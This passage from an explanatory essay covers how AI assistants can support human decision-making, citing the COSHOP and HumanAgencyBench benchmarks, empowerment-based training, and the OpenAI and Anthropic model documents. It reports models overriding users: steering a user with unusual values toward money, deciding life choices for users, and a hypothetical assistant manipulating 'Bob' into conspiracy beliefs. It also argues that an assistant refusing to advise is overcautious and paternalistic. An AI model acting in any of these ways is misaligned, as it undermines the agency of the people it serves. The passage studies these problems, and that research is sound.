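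| Agent | Clothes: target chosen | Films: target chosen | Books: target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Searching wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger agents. Given the shopper's full preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, and 28% when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

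The agents mostly failed to teach shoppers anything. They asked many questions but rarely explained a technical feature unprompted, and their examples often repeated what the shopper already knew. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching before establishing what to search for. By the end of the conversation, no agent had helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences in any of the three catalogues.

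Complete item descriptions partly fix this. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its average score rose from 36% to 46%. In this benchmark, shoppers who had complete descriptions and knew all their preferences picked the right item more often than the agents ranked it first, which is a practical reason to keep well-informed people involved.

COSHOP can't detect manipulation, though, because each shopper's target stays fixed. Saracay and colleagues write of constructing preferences, but the conversation only reveals what the shopper would want, which is closer to Plott's view than to Slovic's. An agent whose examples would steer a real person therefore doesn't score lower. AI companies have since released much stronger models than these five.

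### Trying things out

Ana may be able to choose a sweater from examples on a screen, but she would learn more about a school by spending a day in one. Her assistant could arrange the visit and also serve her an unfamiliar dinner now and then. Finding a favourite more than makes up for one disappointing meal, as the calculation with 20 dinners showed.

Sampling options helps people form preferences and lets others see them. In 1998, Dennis Reid and two colleagues tested this with a few people who had severe multiple disabilities and were about to start work at a publishing company. Before the jobs began, the researchers offered them pairs of tasks from the work and recorded which ones they picked. The picks predicted which tasks they preferred once they were working. The study was tiny, but it compared what people chose in a trial with what they chose in real life, which most research on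 AI assistants doesn't do.

The assistant also has to tell Ana when it is experimenting. If she thinks a strange dinner is its best guess at what she wants, she may conclude that it has misunderstood her and stop correcting it. She could agree to one experiment every two weeks, and none on evenings when she has visitors.

### Questions that could change the answer

People's time is short, so an assistant should ask the questions whose answers tell it most. If it gives a probability $p$ that Ana will say yes, and she answers reliably, the question yields on average

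$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A question with even odds yields one bit. Asking Ana to confirm something that the assistant is already 95% sure of yields 0.29 bits. In COSHOP, a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm preferences that they had already stated clearly.

The formula has two weaknesses. An answer can be very uncertain but not matter because the assistant would recommend the same job either way. And the assistant learns nothing from a question with two equally likely answers if Ana can't answer it or makes something up to move the conversation along.

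In a 2023 study, Belinda Li and colleagues used language models to question people about their tastes and moral views, through open questions or tricky cases. People's answers often predicted their later judgements better than instructions or examples they had supplied themselves. Participants also found the questions less effort and said they raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so good questions can help people form preferences as well as express them.

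How often an assistant asks also matters. In the career study, the people the agent pressed hardest to decide ended up with the most doubts, so an assistant should accept "I don't know yet" as an answer.

### Leaving important decisions with the user

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants do several of these things unprompted. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. It measures six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. An AI model marks each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

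| What the assistant should do | Average score of 20 models |
|---|---|
| Ask when a request lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| Respect the user's values, even odd ones | 41.6% |
| Correct a false claim that the user repeats | 30.7% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Guide a learner without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Decline to act as a partner or personal adviser | 37.2% |

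Requests about life decisions resemble Ana's situation. A simulated user asks the model to decide something important, promises to act on the reply, and gives reasons for the model to choose, such as stress. The typical model expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 61% and OpenAI's averaged 21%, with OpenAI's ranging from 2% to 49%.

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. In those tests, a user might care about palindromic numbers and have to give up money to get them. The models often steered the user towards the money. Ana might face the same problem if she turned down a higher salary for a reason few people share.

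An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on asking for missing information, far above any other model. But its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked the AI marker by having 468 people score 900 of the replies. Its agreement with people's average score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 for leaving decisions to the user but 0.29 for guiding learners. People also disagreed with one another, so the mismatch partly reflects different views of what good support looks like.

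The benchmark measures single replies, not their effects on people. A model could score well by handing a decision back to a user who then chooses at random. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users would reasonably prefer a lower-scoring assistant, and that many effects on agency develop too slowly for such a test to detect. The 20 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

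### Rewarding an assistant for keeping options open

Developers could instead train assistants to increase people's power to affect what happens, without trying to learn what they want. Researchers call this power empowerment. One standard definition is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s')$$

Here $a$ is what the person does, $s'$ is what happens afterwards, and $I$ measures how much an observer can learn about the result from her action. The maximum is over all the ways she could act. If nothing she does affects the result, the maximum is zero, and she lacks control in Maier and Seligman's sense.

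Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train it, they took programs that people had written and cut each one at a random point. A language model estimated how likely the next stretch of text was, and the assistant learned to continue only while the combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%, the combined probability after each word is 95%, 86%, 68% and 21%, so the assistant writes three words and stops.

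In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted them 31% more often. The group was small, but the result suggests that people sometimes like an assistant better when it does less.

The same method could let Ana's assistant write the greeting in her reply to a wedding invitation and stop before accepting or declining. But if 90% of people accept wedding invitations, "I'd love to come" is predictable text, and the assistant would write it for Ana even if she dreads weddings. The method finds the points where people in general differ, but someone with unusual tastes also needs to choose at points where nearly everyone else does the same thing.

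Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure more directly how many goals a person could achieve. A person's power in state $s$ is

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she pursued it, and $\zeta$ sets how heavily the measure penalises uncertainty. If Ana could be certain of getting whichever of four jobs she tried for, she would have $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, then with $\zeta = 2$ the sum would be $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and she would have 0 bits.

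The probabilities take into account what a person knows and how well she reasons. A school job that Ana has never heard of adds little to her score until someone tells her about it, so the AI has a reason to inform her. The AI also has a reason to make commitments in advance, such as promising to stop whenever she tells it to. When the AI serves several people, the formula for combining their scores protects those with the least power. Under this formula, no gain in power for someone who already has a choice can outweigh taking away another person's last choice between two options.

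Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid inferring what people want, because preferences change and are hard to identify from behaviour. An AI that followed their rule would have no direct reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since it would get no reward for his satisfaction. They have worked out how such an AI would behave in simple model situations, but haven't tested it on people.

More options don't necessarily help people form preferences. If the assistant found Ana four more jobs that she was certain to get, her power would rise from 2 bits to 3, but she might be no closer to knowing which one she wanted. In a well-known experiment, shoppers who saw 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw 6. A 2010 review of 50 such experiments found that extra options had an average effect near zero. A later review found that large selections cause more trouble when people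 are unsure of their preferences, which is when Ana would most need help.

People also have good reasons to give up options, such as when they have children, move abroad or sign a three-year contract. An assistant that maximised Ana's options might discourage her from committing to a job she wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure is more useful as a safeguard, to flag when an assistant is about to remove choices she hasn't agreed to give up.

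### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

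The Japanese article *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the previous version. Under the new text, if doing a task for the user would get in the way of a skill they want to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose whether to hand over the task or work on it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, which would stop Ana's assistant from treating a finished plate of fish as a statement that she likes fish.

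In one example in the Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Under the Spec, the model should ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding, rather than order the cake without comment or refuse.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the same problem. The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz likes much of the spec but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

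*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest.

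The two companies agree on most cases but differ more in method. OpenAI relies mainly on ranked principles, while Anthropic, as Mowshowitz notes, puts more weight on character and virtue. Anthropic's test of reflection gives Claude more room to act on a judgement about what is good for someone. That could protect a user who has slipped into asking Claude to decide everything, but Claude could misjudge her. OpenAI's approach of asking the user reduces that risk, though it helps less if she always answers "just do it". Neither approach can reliably detect adaptive preferences, and nor can Kanwal and Tran's test of looking back.

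These documents also state the companies' aims, not results. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes the text as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, while Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. We would learn more from an independent test of both companies' current models on requests like Ana's than from the documents' wording.

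### Supported decision-making

People with intellectual disabilities have long had to deal with helpers who make decisions for them. Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the legal power to choose where a person lives or how she spends her money. In supported decision-making, the person keeps that power and picks supporters who explain options, help her think through the consequences and tell others what she has decided.

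The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires countries to provide support of this kind. The committee that oversees the convention says that if others can't establish what a person wants after real effort, they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her interests. An AI assistant could follow the same rule when Ana hasn't said what she wants.

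Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down's syndrome, went to court to leave a group home where her guardians had placed her. In 2013, a Virginia judge let her live with the friends she had chosen. The judge made them her guardians for one year to help her move to supported decision-making.

The evidence that this support works is encouraging but thin, and comes mostly from interviews in small pilots, including one in Massachusetts with nine participants. In a 1997 study, Michael Wehmeyer and Michelle Schwartz followed 80 students with learning or intellectual disabilities for a year after they left school. About 80% of those who scored high on self-determination had paid work, compared with 43% of those who scored low. More capable students may have scored higher and also found jobs more easily, so the study doesn't show that practice at choosing caused the gap.

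Facilitated communication, a related practice, shows how badly support can go wrong. A helper steadies the hand of someone who can't speak as they type. Many families believed they were hearing from their children for the first time. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed typists and their helpers different pictures without telling the helpers that the pictures differed. The typists never named their own picture correctly, and often typed the name of the picture the helper had seen. The helpers were sincere and didn't know they were writing the messages themselves.

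Developers could use the same method to test whose preferences an assistant's drafts express. They could tell the assistant that a user, Ana, wants to attend a wedding when she would rather not go, and see whether the reply she sends follows her wishes or the false information. If it follows the false information, her approval of drafts isn't good evidence of what she wants.

### When leaving the choice to someone is an imposition

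Measures that keep people choosing can themselves be paternalistic. If Ana asks which job to take and the assistant replies with questions, it overrides her clear preference about how to make the decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He points out that people often have good reasons to let someone else decide. They may be busy, lack expertise, or not want to blame themselves if things go badly.

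These designs also take more effort for some people than for others. A nurse coming off a night shift has less energy for reflection than someone with a free afternoon, and Buçinca's results suggest that the people who benefit most are those who already enjoy thinking. Wealthy people can pay advisers to tell them what to do. It would be odd to deny everyone else that service on the grounds that deciding is good for them.

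It is also unclear whether developers should decide which choices matter. They might require Ana to choose her own job but let her delegate dinner, when she might care more about cooking. And if the assistant refused to advise her about jobs, her colleagues and job advertisements would still influence her.

This is a strong argument against refusing to answer, but a much weaker one against asking Ana one question first, which takes her ten seconds and can be skipped. The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study preferred the assistant that stopped sooner, and most of the people who examined their own chat records wanted help with thinking at least as much as they wanted to be told what to do. Developers could miss these preferences because users tend to rate verdicts highly in the moment.

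Letting users set the level of help answers much of the objection. Ana could have the assistant order groceries without asking, show her its draft messages to friends before sending them, and help her think about jobs without choosing one for her. She could change these settings at any time, and the assistant would still give her a straight answer whenever she insisted on one.

Most people keep the default setting for how much to delegate, so the developer still makes that choice for many of them. Someone who has delegated everything for a year may also choose full delegation because she no longer trusts her own judgement. The assistant could ask her again every few months how much she wants to delegate and show her which decisions it had made. Nobody has tested whether such reviews change what people do.

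### "Should I take this job?"

Suppose the clinic and the school have both offered Ana a job, and the clinic wants an answer in ten days. The clinic pays $6,000 a year more, but she would work 100 late shifts a year there and none at the school. She asks her assistant whether to take the clinic job.

An assistant built to answer directly would compare salaries and commuting times and tell Ana to take the job. She might accept within a minute and be happy. The advice could even be right if the assistant already knew how much she values her evenings. But she would not have compared the options herself, and her acceptance would reveal little about what she wants.

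An assistant built never to decide for Ana would list things to consider and tell her that only she can choose. It would probably score well for leaving important decisions to the user. But Ana has just finished a shift, and she might close the window and ask another chatbot.

An assistant built to help Ana decide would begin by asking which way she is leaning. It would work out that the clinic is offering $60 for each late shift, and ask whether she would give up $60 to be at home for an evening. It would learn little by asking about $5 or $500, because it could guess her answer. It might also explain that a school nurse is often the only health worker in the building, which she may not have considered. It could then make the best case for each job and for staying at the hospital, and arrange for her to spend a day at the clinic and another at the school before the deadline.

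If Ana still wanted a recommendation, the assistant would suggest the school job unless an evening at home is worth less than $60 to her. She could disagree by naming a different figure, and the assistant would learn from her answer. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but nobody has tested them together on people choosing real jobs.
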